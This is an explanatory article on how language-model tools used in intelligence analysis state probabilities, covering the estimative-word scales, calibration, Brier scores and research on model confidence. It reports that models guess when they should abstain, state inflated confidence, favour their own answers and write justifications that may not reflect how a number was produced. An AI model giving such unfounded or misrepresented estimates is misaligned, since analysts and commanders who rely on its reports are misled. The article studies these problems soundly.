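# Unfounded probability estimates from language-model intelligence analysis tools

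## What a probability means in an intelligence assessment

An intelligence assessment is a written judgment that analysts prepare for a government or a military commander about something the reader cannot observe directly, such as a rival's plans, a weapons program or a ship's cargo. These judgments are rarely certain, so they come with a likelihood. For example, an analyst might write, "We judge it 70% likely that the ship carries missile parts." Intelligence and military staff now use language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to read reports, draft sentences like this one and supply the likelihood. The models readily give a stated probability, meaning a percentage or a probability word such as "likely" in the text of the answer, but often it isn't based on a method that anyone could check.

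The sentence about the ship can go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. The model may present as fact something its sources do not support, such as that the ship loaded at a naval port when no report places it there. This is usually called hallucination. Or the model may get every fact about the ship right but attach a 70% probability that has no basis. Checking the facts against the source documents will catch the invented port but may well miss the 70%, since the documents often contain no number to compare it with.

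A probability such as 70% needs something to give it meaning. Intelligence services worked on parts of this problem for decades before language models arrived, largely because their own analysts kept misunderstanding one another.

### Fixed meanings for estimative words

In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of the country's intelligence agencies, called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the sentence, and their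 answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart that tied estimative words, such as "probable" and "almost certain", to odds. Their first attempt began with eleven phrases and attached a number to each. They dropped it, since the intelligence data they worked with were too inexact to justify such fine distinctions, and since a phrase could not convey exact odds to a reader even in the rare cases where an analyst had them. The second began with the numbers and had five grades between impossibility and certainty:

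- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent never got the agencies to agree on the chart. Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", held that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense. Kent conceded one of their arguments, that plenty of readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer defines it. The confusion extended well beyond one board. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

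Kent also held that when the evidence does not support any odds, the estimator should give none and write only that the event is "possible", without adding "serious" or "distinct". This rule gets less attention than his chart but matters more here.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets a binding scale for expressing likelihood in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The January 2015 text replaced a 2007 version and remains in force, with later technical amendments that did not change the scale. An assessment that expresses likelihood in words must use terms from one of two sets.

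| Range | Terms in the first set | Terms in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The ship's 70% falls under "likely", along with everything from 55% to 80%. Converting a number into a word therefore loses information, and a reader who wants the number back has to guess it. The scale also differs from Kent's, in which "almost certain" began at about 87%, a figure that counts as "very likely" under the directive.

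Analysts may not follow the scale closely. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, called it restrictive and cumbersome and thought that analysts seldom consult it, though this is one person's impression and isn't based on a count.

The directive tells an analyst who already has 70% in mind to call the event "likely", but it gives only general guidance on how to arrive at 70%. Analysts should explain the basis for their uncertainty, describe the quality of their sources, note gaps, and say which developments would change the judgment. These are sensible requirements, but an analyst could meet all of them and still have picked the number by feel.

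### Why confidence gets a separate rating

Suppose two analysts assessing the same ship both give a probability of 70%. One bases it on boarding records for several hundred similar ships, the other on a single informant's tip and a hunch about how far to trust it. One more tip would hardly change the first analyst's estimate but might move the second's to 30% or 90%. A reader deciding whether to board the ship now or wait for better information needs to know what evidence the estimate is based on.

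Analysts convey this information with a rating of analytic confidence, usually low, moderate or high. Under the directive, the rating may reflect the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the number and quality of sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Likelihood concerns the event itself. Because readers confuse the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have moderate confidence that the ship likely carries missile parts" breaks this rule, so the analyst has to state how likely the ship is to carry the parts in one sentence and the confidence in that judgment in another.

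*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the estimate that preceded the invasion of Iraq, ended its key judgments with a list of confidence levels, but the key judgments did not define those levels. The list gave high confidence to the judgment that Iraq possessed forbidden chemical and biological weapons, and low confidence to judgments about when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. It gave moderate confidence to the judgment that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was "likely" to have one by 2007 to 2009. A reader could take "moderate" to mean that the chance of an Iraqi bomb was somewhat lower than "likely", or that a bomb was likely but the evidence was middling. The rating could also apply to the absence of a weapon in 2002, to the forecast for 2007 to 2009, or to both.

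Officials cut the box from the public version (Carnegie Endowment, 2004), so many readers never saw it.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, produced by the presidential commission that examined the failure, found the estimate's main claims on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on drones "all wrong". The agencies had got almost nothing right except that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range. The commission accepted that analysts must often work from limited evidence, but faulted them for failing to convey how limited it was. The clearest example is the claim that Baghdad had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The estimate stated this as fact, with no probability word, although virtually all the information came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A defined confidence rating might have led somebody to record that the claim depended on him, though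 it would not have exposed him as a fabricator.

The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) questioned whether the two ratings can be kept separate. It cited the 2007 estimate on Iran, which expressed low confidence that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material, and asked how evidence that deserves so little trust could make anything probable. The objection is strong at the ends of the probability scale. Poor evidence should pull an estimate back toward the base rate, which is how often the thing happens in comparable cases, so "almost certain" with low confidence makes little sense unless the base rate is itself extreme. The pairing is harmless in the middle of the scale, where the analyst with one informant can honestly say 70% and add that the figure may change within the week.

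### Four tests of a grounded estimate

A grounded estimate comes from a method that others can inspect and repeat, or from a source whose past forecasts on similar questions have been scored. Four tests help show whether an estimate is grounded, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

An analyst can use past inspections to calculate the probability that a ship is carrying missile parts. Suppose inspectors have boarded 40 of its operator's ships and found missile parts on 20 of them. Of those 20, 14 had switched off their tracking signal, as had 6 of the 20 clean ships. The ship in question has its signal off. Of the 20 boarded ships with their signal off, 14 carried parts, so the probability is 70%. The same calculation can be done in odds. The base rate is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Ships with parts were 14/6, or about 2.3, times as likely as clean ships to have their signal off, so the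 odds become 7 to 3, which is 70%.

Anyone can now challenge the figure. Twenty ships is a small sample, and inspectors may have boarded only ships that already looked suspicious, which would make the base rate too high. The trail is valuable because it makes these objections possible. Reasons placed next to a number do not necessarily form a trail. If another analyst could just as easily reach 40% or 90% from the same reasons, they do not explain the number. The trail also has to lead back to the original sources. The WMD Commission noticed that daily reports on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

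Probability estimates are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. If the chance that the ship carries missile parts is 70%, the chance that it does not is 30%, and the chance that it carries them *and* is bound for a particular port cannot exceed 70%. If a tool gives 70% to the first claim and, when asked separately, 45% to its opposite, the two numbers cannot both be right. Checking for coherence takes very little effort and doesn't require knowing what the ship carried. But it is a weak test, because a made-up estimate passes as long as the probabilities of the claim and its opposite add up to 100%.

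A probability estimate is stable if rewording the question barely changes it. For example, "How likely is it that the ship carries missile parts?" and "What are the chances that missile parts are among the ship's cargo?" mean the same thing, so the same evidence should produce about the same answer to both. A drift from 70% to 68% is not a concern, but a drop to 45% would mean that the phrasing had determined a good part of the answer. Stability is not enough on its own, because a source that answers 70% to every question is perfectly stable. The estimate should also change when the evidence does.

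The remaining test is whether the source is calibrated on similar questions, meaning that its stated probabilities match what happens. Events it gives a 70% probability should occur about 70% of the time. The similarity matters a lot, because a good record on elections is weak evidence that a source can estimate the probability of what is in a ship's hold.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. If the ship turns out to be empty, that does not make the 70% wrong, since 30% of such ships should be empty. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one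 who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

Here are two invented forecasters and five ships, four of which turn out to carry missile parts.

| Ship | Parts found? | Forecaster A | Squared gap | Forecaster B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 4 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
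| 5 | no | 80% | 0.64 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.16 | | 0.048 |

Forecaster A said 80% five times and the event happened four times, so A was perfectly calibrated on these ships. But A's forecasts are not much use to a captain with one boarding party, because they don't show which ship to leave alone. Anyone who knew only the base rate of four in five could have earned the same Brier score of 0.16. Forecaster B distinguished between the ships, which the Brier score rewards. A model can therefore be "well calibrated" without providing any information beyond the base rate. Its Brier score also means little unless it is compared with the score from forecasting the base rate every time.

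Five forecasts are also far too few to establish calibration. Even if every ship had an 80% chance of carrying parts, exactly four out of five would carry them only about 41% of the time. With a hundred separate forecasts of 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually see between 61 and 79 of the events happen. Such records are hard to build in intelligence work because many questions are one of a kind and many are never answered, as when nobody boards the ship. ODNI asks for judgments clear enough to be checked later for accuracy, but the directive sets no scoring rule and requires no running record.

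A number can fail the trail test and still be calibrated. Before a search begins, a harbor officer might write down the probability that each of two thousand ships is carrying contraband, without being able to say where the percentages come from. If about 70% of the ships marked 70% turn out to have contraband aboard, it would be foolish to ignore the officer's estimates, because that record grounds them for similar ships. But without a trail, a commander who doubts a figure has no step in the reasoning to dispute, and cannot tell from the officer's next 70% whether the smugglers have changed their habits. A number can also have a complete trail and be badly calibrated, as the calculation from 40 boarded ships will be if the inspectors chose an unrepresentative set.

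### What an analysis tool consists of

The analysis tools that produce such numbers combine a language model with search, databases and report templates. When a user types a question, a retrieval program searches a collection of documents and selects passages that seem relevant. The software gives the model those passages, the question and some instructions, and the model writes an answer. A template organizes the answer under headings for key judgments, sources, likelihood and confidence.

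Retrieval finds text, the template leaves a space for a likelihood, and the model fills it. Unless the builders have added a statistical method or a record of past cases, no part of the tool does anything like the calculation with the 40 ships. Retrieval can greatly improve the facts in an answer without giving the number a better basis. The finished page will still look like one that a trained analyst wrote to standard, and Directive 203 applies to every analytic product, with no separate rule for machine-drafted text.

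### Where such tools are in use

United States policy is to deploy these systems quickly. On January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued a memorandum on its AI strategy. It called for giving three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models, at all classification levels, through a platform named GenAI.mil. New models should reach users within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum also gave officials 30 days to open routes for AI to exploit intelligence data, and started a project on AI agents for "battle management and decision support". It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

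The same memorandum orders officials to track how fast systems deploy, how much people use them and how the systems affect missions, and to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". The unclassified text does not order them to score the models' probability estimates against outcomes. It lists testing and evaluation among the areas in which officials should remove "blockers".

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) lists GenAI.mil among the strategy's lead projects, and its project page names Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples of the models on offer. In June, CDAO (2026) announced that GAMECHANGER, a search application for the department's policy documents, would move to the platform. GAMECHANGER performs the retrieval step of an analysis tool, but on policy documents instead of intelligence reports. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that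 ChatGPT became available on August 31, after months of security testing, with approval for unclassified work. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published the next day, describes the rollout of ChatGPT and Grok as an expansion of the platform beyond Gemini and part of a push to take AI deeper into everyday military work. By late September, a senior official was citing more than two million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). That count covers every sort of office task, and the share of those users who draft assessments or ask for likelihoods could be large or tiny.

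The CIA has published less detail. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology and had to "move fast" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, carried two articles on AI in September, both expressing personal views and not agency policy. *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argued that generative AI adds to the pressure on agencies to change radically how they work, and that if they don't, they risk becoming obsolete before they notice. *ai and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, started from the older idea that intelligence is itself a kind of delegation, in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to people who can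 gather and interpret what they cannot. An analyst who asks a model how likely it is that the ship carries missile parts delegates some of that sense-making again, this time to the model.

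## How a language model comes to state a probability

A language model produces "70%" the same way it produces the rest of a sentence, one short piece of text at a time. Information about ships can still affect the number.

### From prompt to "70%"

The analysis tool joins the question, the retrieved passages and its instructions into one prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into token probabilities, which are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

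A separate step picks one token. *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026), a finance paper on these weights, calls this step the decoding strategy and distinguishes it from the model's network. This step may always take the token with the largest weight, or draw one at random in proportion to the weights. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

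Suppose the draft so far ends with "The chance that the ship carries missile parts is". The weights for the next token might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Next token | Token probability |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0.34 |
| 60 | 0.22 |
| 75 | 0.16 |
| 80 | 0.12 |
| 65 | 0.09 |
| all others | 0.07 |

The 0.34 is the chance that the model writes "70" at this point. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, about a third of runs on the same evidence would report 70% and about a fifth would report 60%. If it always takes the most likely token, every run reports 70%, which looks steady even though "60" was also fairly likely. Some models write the number as two tokens, and its probability is then the product of the two, for instance 0.40 for "7" times 0.85 for "0" after it, which gives 0.34.

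These weights measure how likely the model is to write each number, not how likely the ship is to carry missile parts. The model writes "70" here by the same process it would use to write "70" in a street address. If the weight on "70" rose to 0.99, the tool would report 70% nearly every time, but the hold would be no more likely to contain missile parts.

### Asking a chatbot for its own figures

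Officers have read a confusing version of this distinction. In August 2025, CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, ran a commentary by Nicholas Clark, a statistician and retired colonel who had served as an intelligence officer in special operations. Clark warned against relying too heavily on generative AI and explained, broadly correctly, that a model assigns a probability to each possible next word. For "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", Clark's table listed "dog" at about 85%, "cat" at about 5%, "boy" at about 3%, "man" at about 2% and "cow" at about 1%.

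The article introduces the table with the words "if instead we ask the algorithm", so Clark apparently typed a request into ChatGPT and printed the reply. The model writes such a table token by token, and the "85" in it is a piece of text with its own token probability, not a reading of the internal figures. The chat does not insert the weights behind "dog" into the prompt, so the model cannot copy them. A programmer has to get the real weights from the software that runs the model, as Chen and colleagues did for GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

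A small inconsistency in Clark's figures is a reason for caution. A second table covers the next three words, and the four entries that begin with "dog" have probabilities of about 65%, 10%, 7% and 6%. These add up to 88%, more than the 85% for "dog" alone, although phrases that begin with "dog" cannot together be more likely than "dog" itself. The figures are approximate, so rounding might explain the excess. Real token probabilities couldn't produce it, because the probability of a longer phrase is the probability of its first word multiplied by numbers no greater than 1.

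Linguists have studied for some years how a language model's answers to questions differ from direct measurements of its probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) states its conclusion in its title. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran a stricter test on 21 open models. They measured how much more probability a model gave to one word or sentence than to another, then asked the model which was better. If a model could read its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as the same design trained from a different random start. The researchers found that they did not. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between stated and measured preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model.

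When asked, most models chose the grammatical sentence well above chance. Their answers seem to draw on general knowledge about language, without any special access to the weights. Song and colleagues note that a larger commercial model might do better. Even so, the reply to a request like the one Clark appears to have typed can't be assumed to contain internal figures.

### Whether models quantify uncertainty

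Clark also writes that these algorithms "do not quantify uncertainty", and considers this a serious problem for analysts, whose superiors ask them how certain they are. As a description of what a chat window guarantees, that is fair. As a description of the models it is too strong, because both the token probabilities and the stated numbers carry some information about whether an answer is right. (Researchers call such a number the model's "confidence", which is not the analytic confidence that ODNI asks for. It means the probability that an answer is correct.)

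Token probabilities can help sort a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label 100,000 news items about companies as good or bad for the share price, then checked the labels against the direction of the price that day. GPT-4o was right about 64.5% of the time in the tenth of items where the token probabilities most strongly favored one label, and less than half the time in the lower-confidence groups. But the token probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, far more extreme than the accuracy justified, and Chen and colleagues advise treating them as a ranking and not literally as probabilities.

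The researchers also asked GPT-4o to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. When they used the token probabilities to filter out uncertain stock picks, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, rose from 4.24 to 5.15. Filtering by the stated number brought no improvement.

Other evidence gives more support to stated numbers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, as it rated its own answers to trivia questions. They tested whether the model produces a rating from scratch when the prompt calls for one. They found a confidence signal at the line break directly after the answer, before the model has to give the rating. When they replaced the activity at the line break in a high-confidence question with activity from a low-confidence one, the rating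 fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

The signal also accounted for differences in the ratings that token probabilities did not explain. Kumaran and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question and does not merely report how fluently it produced the words. Gemma rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As in the study by Song and colleagues, the reply draws on real information but is not a readout of the token probabilities.

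The stated number can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two small open models that had answered factual questions wrongly and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. In the cases they used to trace the mechanism, replacing the wrong answer with the right one lowered the scores of tokens that begin high numbers, such as 70 or 90, relative to those that begin low numbers.

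Researchers traced much of the inflation in the models' ratings to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of these components while the model wrote its rating changed the ratings a great deal but left the answers unchanged. On one set of questions, the adjustment improved the Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130 in one model and from 0.495 to 0.146 in the other. Some of that gain may come from lower ratings overall, and models of this size are far weaker than the strongest of 2026.

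Most of these experiments concern trivia answers that are already right or wrong. A forecast about a cargo depends on events outside the text, and a model can judge very well how an answer fits a question without having any evidence about the cargo itself.

### Why guessing pays

By default, training gives a model little incentive to state a probability that reflects its actual uncertainty. The best-known analysis of these incentives, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is about false factual claims, but part of it also applies to probabilities. It compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank.

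Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a chance *p* of naming the ship's last port correctly scores *p* points on average by guessing, so guessing is the better strategy even if *p* is 1%. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent tests of language models and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers select and adjust their models partly by such scores, which favors models that always answer.

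Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold *t*, the grader deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of *p*. A negative score means that "I don't know" would have been better.

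| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | *p* = 60% | *p* = 80% | *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a factual test, and the results show how much the grading scheme matters. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers puts the older model ahead by two points. If one point were deducted for each error, the newer model would lead by 47 points per hundred questions, at −4 against −51.

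Telling models the penalty for wrong answers helps, but not enough. In the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and told them how answers would be scored. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But under terms equivalent to an error penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below the zero they would have earned by answering "I don't know" every time.

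Right-or-wrong grading adds no extra penalty for an invented port, and it ignores an invented percentage entirely. If the answer key says that the ship carried missile parts, "Yes, 55% likely" and "Yes, 99% likely" both earn full marks. The setup of an analysis tool may also push the model to give a likelihood, since a template with a compulsory likelihood field doesn't allow Kent's bare "possible".

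### What would reward an honest number

The error penalty only reveals whether a model's chance of being right lies above or below the threshold. The Brier score grades the number itself. If an event has a true chance *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the average squared gap is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term depends only on the event, so the forecaster cannot change it. The term before it is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as *q* moves away from *p* in either direction. For a ship with a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, stating 50% or 90% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when, as here, both exaggeration and excessive caution raise the average penalty.

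Adapting such a rule to language models takes some work because the rule requires a number and the model outputs tokens. *ConfTuner* (2025) observes that developers do not explicitly train models to state their confidence. Its training method takes the probabilities the model assigns to a set of percentage tokens and rewards the token closest to the true chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 0.667, the best token is "67%".

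The method needs questions with known answers. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be more consistent with themselves, points out that a model can't determine its own accuracy without an outside source of truth. Many intelligence questions, unlike trivia questions, never get a confirmed answer.

### What later training does to calibration

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The training penalty is smallest, on average, when the weights the model gives to possible next tokens match how often each one follows. This produces a kind of calibration to the text. If a third of the sentences like the one about the ship continue with "70", the ideal weight for "70" is about a third, regardless of how many of those ships carried anything.

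On multiple-choice questions, where the next token is the letter of an answer, the weight the model gives a letter at this stage often matches fairly closely how often that answer is correct. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer, which usually makes it more accurate but less calibrated. Charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint in the 2025 preprint show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers, and clearly less so afterward.

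*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models. Its main measure was calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but increased calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format increased the error by another 2.7 points.

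The models also had to state a percentage for each of the four possible answers. The ranges across the six models were as follows, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Version | Calibration error of token probabilities | Calibration error of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.04–0.10 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Instruction-tuned, in chat format | 0.11–0.42 | 0.41–0.71 |

The stated percentages did worse in both versions. The test is harsh because three of the four answers are always wrong, so a model that rates every option highly makes many errors. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite research from 2023 that found instruction-tuned models' stated confidence to be better calibrated than their token probabilities, so it isn't settled which is the better guide.

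The study found that models rated an answer higher when the chat showed it as their own than when it showed the identical answer as the user's. When the models stated their ratings as percentages, the difference averaged 18 points. An analysis tool that drafts a judgment and then rates it in the same conversation may therefore give it a higher rating than it would if the judgment were shown as the user's.

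*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes poor calibration to neglect: "Training optimizes what we measure, and we (generally) do not measure calibration." This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that later training must harm calibration, because training aimed at calibration can improve it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training changed a model from being "confidently wrong" to expressing uncertainty when it was wrong, without degrading its reasoning accuracy. The model already contained the useful signal before this training, which improved how the model converted that signal into a number.

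A model that already favors certain confidence scores can be hard to calibrate with reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer and a confidence score. Reinforcement learning can reward only the scores a model produces. If a model nearly always writes 95%, training has few chances to reward 40% when that would have scored better. The paper's solution is to broaden the range of scores with worked examples before reinforcement learning.

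### Whether the reasons explain the number

An assessment usually gives reasons for its probability, and a fluent paragraph about the ship's route and owner makes 70% look like a conclusion. Whether the reasons produced the number depends partly on which the model wrote first. The model generates each token from the text before it, so reasons written after "70%" cannot have caused that number and are written to fit it.

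The order matters for short answers too. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the weights for "positive" and "negative" are equal, so chance decides which word the model writes. Its stated confidence should then be low whichever word it writes. But GPT-4o systematically stated higher confidence after writing "positive", regardless of the weights. A tool that writes "likely" in its first sentence by chance may likewise go on to give a number and reasons that suit the word.

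Reasons written before the number can influence it, because the model computes the weights for "70" from text that includes those reasons. This is an advantage of reasoning models, but the reasons may not fully explain the number. A model could list the ship's silent tracking signal and unusual route, then write a figure that depended mostly on how similar reports usually end.

The closest experiments concern self-reports rather than intelligence assessments. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make decisions for fictitious characters according to hidden preferences, so the researchers knew how much each factor should count. They then compared the models' descriptions of those preferences with what the models had learned. Some models described the preferences accurately even though nobody had trained them to do so, while others did not. In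 the accurate models, the computation behind the decision more closely resembled the computation behind the report, but a reader who sees only the report can't compare the two.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports a weaker result on a harder test. Researchers altered the computation in eight open models and asked each model whether anything had changed. The models' reports contained no detectable information about the change. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered that nothing had changed in all 94 altered trials and all 96 unaltered ones that gave a usable report. Its stated confidence differed enough between altered and unaltered trials to predict better than chance whether its report was correct, as did one other model's. A model's stated confidence can therefore be slightly informative even when its report is not. Neither experiment tested a model's written justification for an estimate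 such as 70%, but both give reason to doubt that such an explanation describes how the model produced the number.

### Three routes to the same 70%

An analyst might ask the tool about the ship on three occasions and each time receive a finished page that reads, "We judge it 70% likely that the ship carries missile parts."

In one case, the retrieval program found a partner navy's report that gave the 70% figure, and the model copied it, so the tool did no estimating. The figure is as reliable as the navy's method if the report concerns this ship and this voyage. An analyst can check the ship and voyage by opening the report.

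On another occasion, the tool queried a database of past boardings, and a short program calculated what share of the ships with their tracking signal off had carried missile parts. The model wrote the result into the sentence. Someone else can rerun the query and the program.

In the remaining case, the documents contained no probability and the tool ran no calculation. The model wrote "70" because that token was likely to follow a page of text that resembled an intelligence assessment. The number may reflect something useful that the model learned in training, but the analyst cannot check this without a record of scored forecasts. If the analyst asks for the basis of the number, the model may well produce a plausible paragraph about shipping patterns.

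An analyst could not tell which of the three figures to trust even from the token probabilities. When "70%" already appears in a retrieved report or a program's output, the model will probably give "70" a weight close to 1, because copying is easy. The weight would be just as high if the partner navy had made the figure up. To tell the three pages apart, the analyst needs the tool's log of the passages it retrieved and the programs it ran.

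## Experiments on probability words, wording and consistency

An analyst with no log to consult can still test a model's estimate by asking what the model means by "likely", rewording the question, or asking about the opposite event, and then comparing the answers. These tests don't require knowing the outcome, so an analyst can use them even on an estimate about a ship that nobody will ever board. Researchers have tried all of them on language models.

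### What models mean by "likely"

Kent's colleagues read the same phrase as anything from 20% to 80%, so a fair test compares a model with many people. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024; later published in *npj Complexity*) used 17 expressions that 123 people had rated in an online survey. The researchers put each expression into short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked models how probable the event was. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 of the 17 expressions, and GPT-3.5's on 11.

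| Expression | Gap between GPT-4's median and people's |
|---|---|
| likely | 15 points |
| probable, unlikely, little chance, we doubt | 10 points each |
| almost certain, highly likely, about even | none |

Kejriwal (2026), one of the researchers, later wrote in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that a model might, for example, use "likely" to mean 80% while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. Both figures fall within the 55% to 80% range that Directive 203 assigns to "likely", so a draft could comply with the directive and still leave its reader with an estimate about 15 points too low.

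In August 2026, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) reported in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* on 19 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both much newer than GPT-4. They asked each model ten times what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, and compared the average answers with human readings pooled from 20 earlier studies. The models did well overall, putting the expressions in the same order as people do and almost exactly matching human readings of "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

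The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The human average combines two readings, since some people take the word to mean almost no chance and others about an even one. "Possible" is not on the directive's list. If a tool uses it in a draft anyway, the models' 51% would count as "roughly even chance" and the human 37% as "unlikely", while a reader who follows Kent would not attach a number to it.

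Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. They did the same for "likely" and "probable", but by about two points less on average, and the evidence for that difference is weak. A commander who reads that an attack is "unlikely" may therefore imagine a smaller chance than the model would give if asked for a number.

These experiments show how a model converts a probability word to a number on request, but not whether it had estimated any probability when it wrote the word in a draft. Neither study gave the models the directive's table, and a tool with the table in its instructions might stay closer to the official ranges.

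Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but did not remove the upward shift. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, once concluded that "impossible" meant a 90% probability. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would appear in ordinary text.

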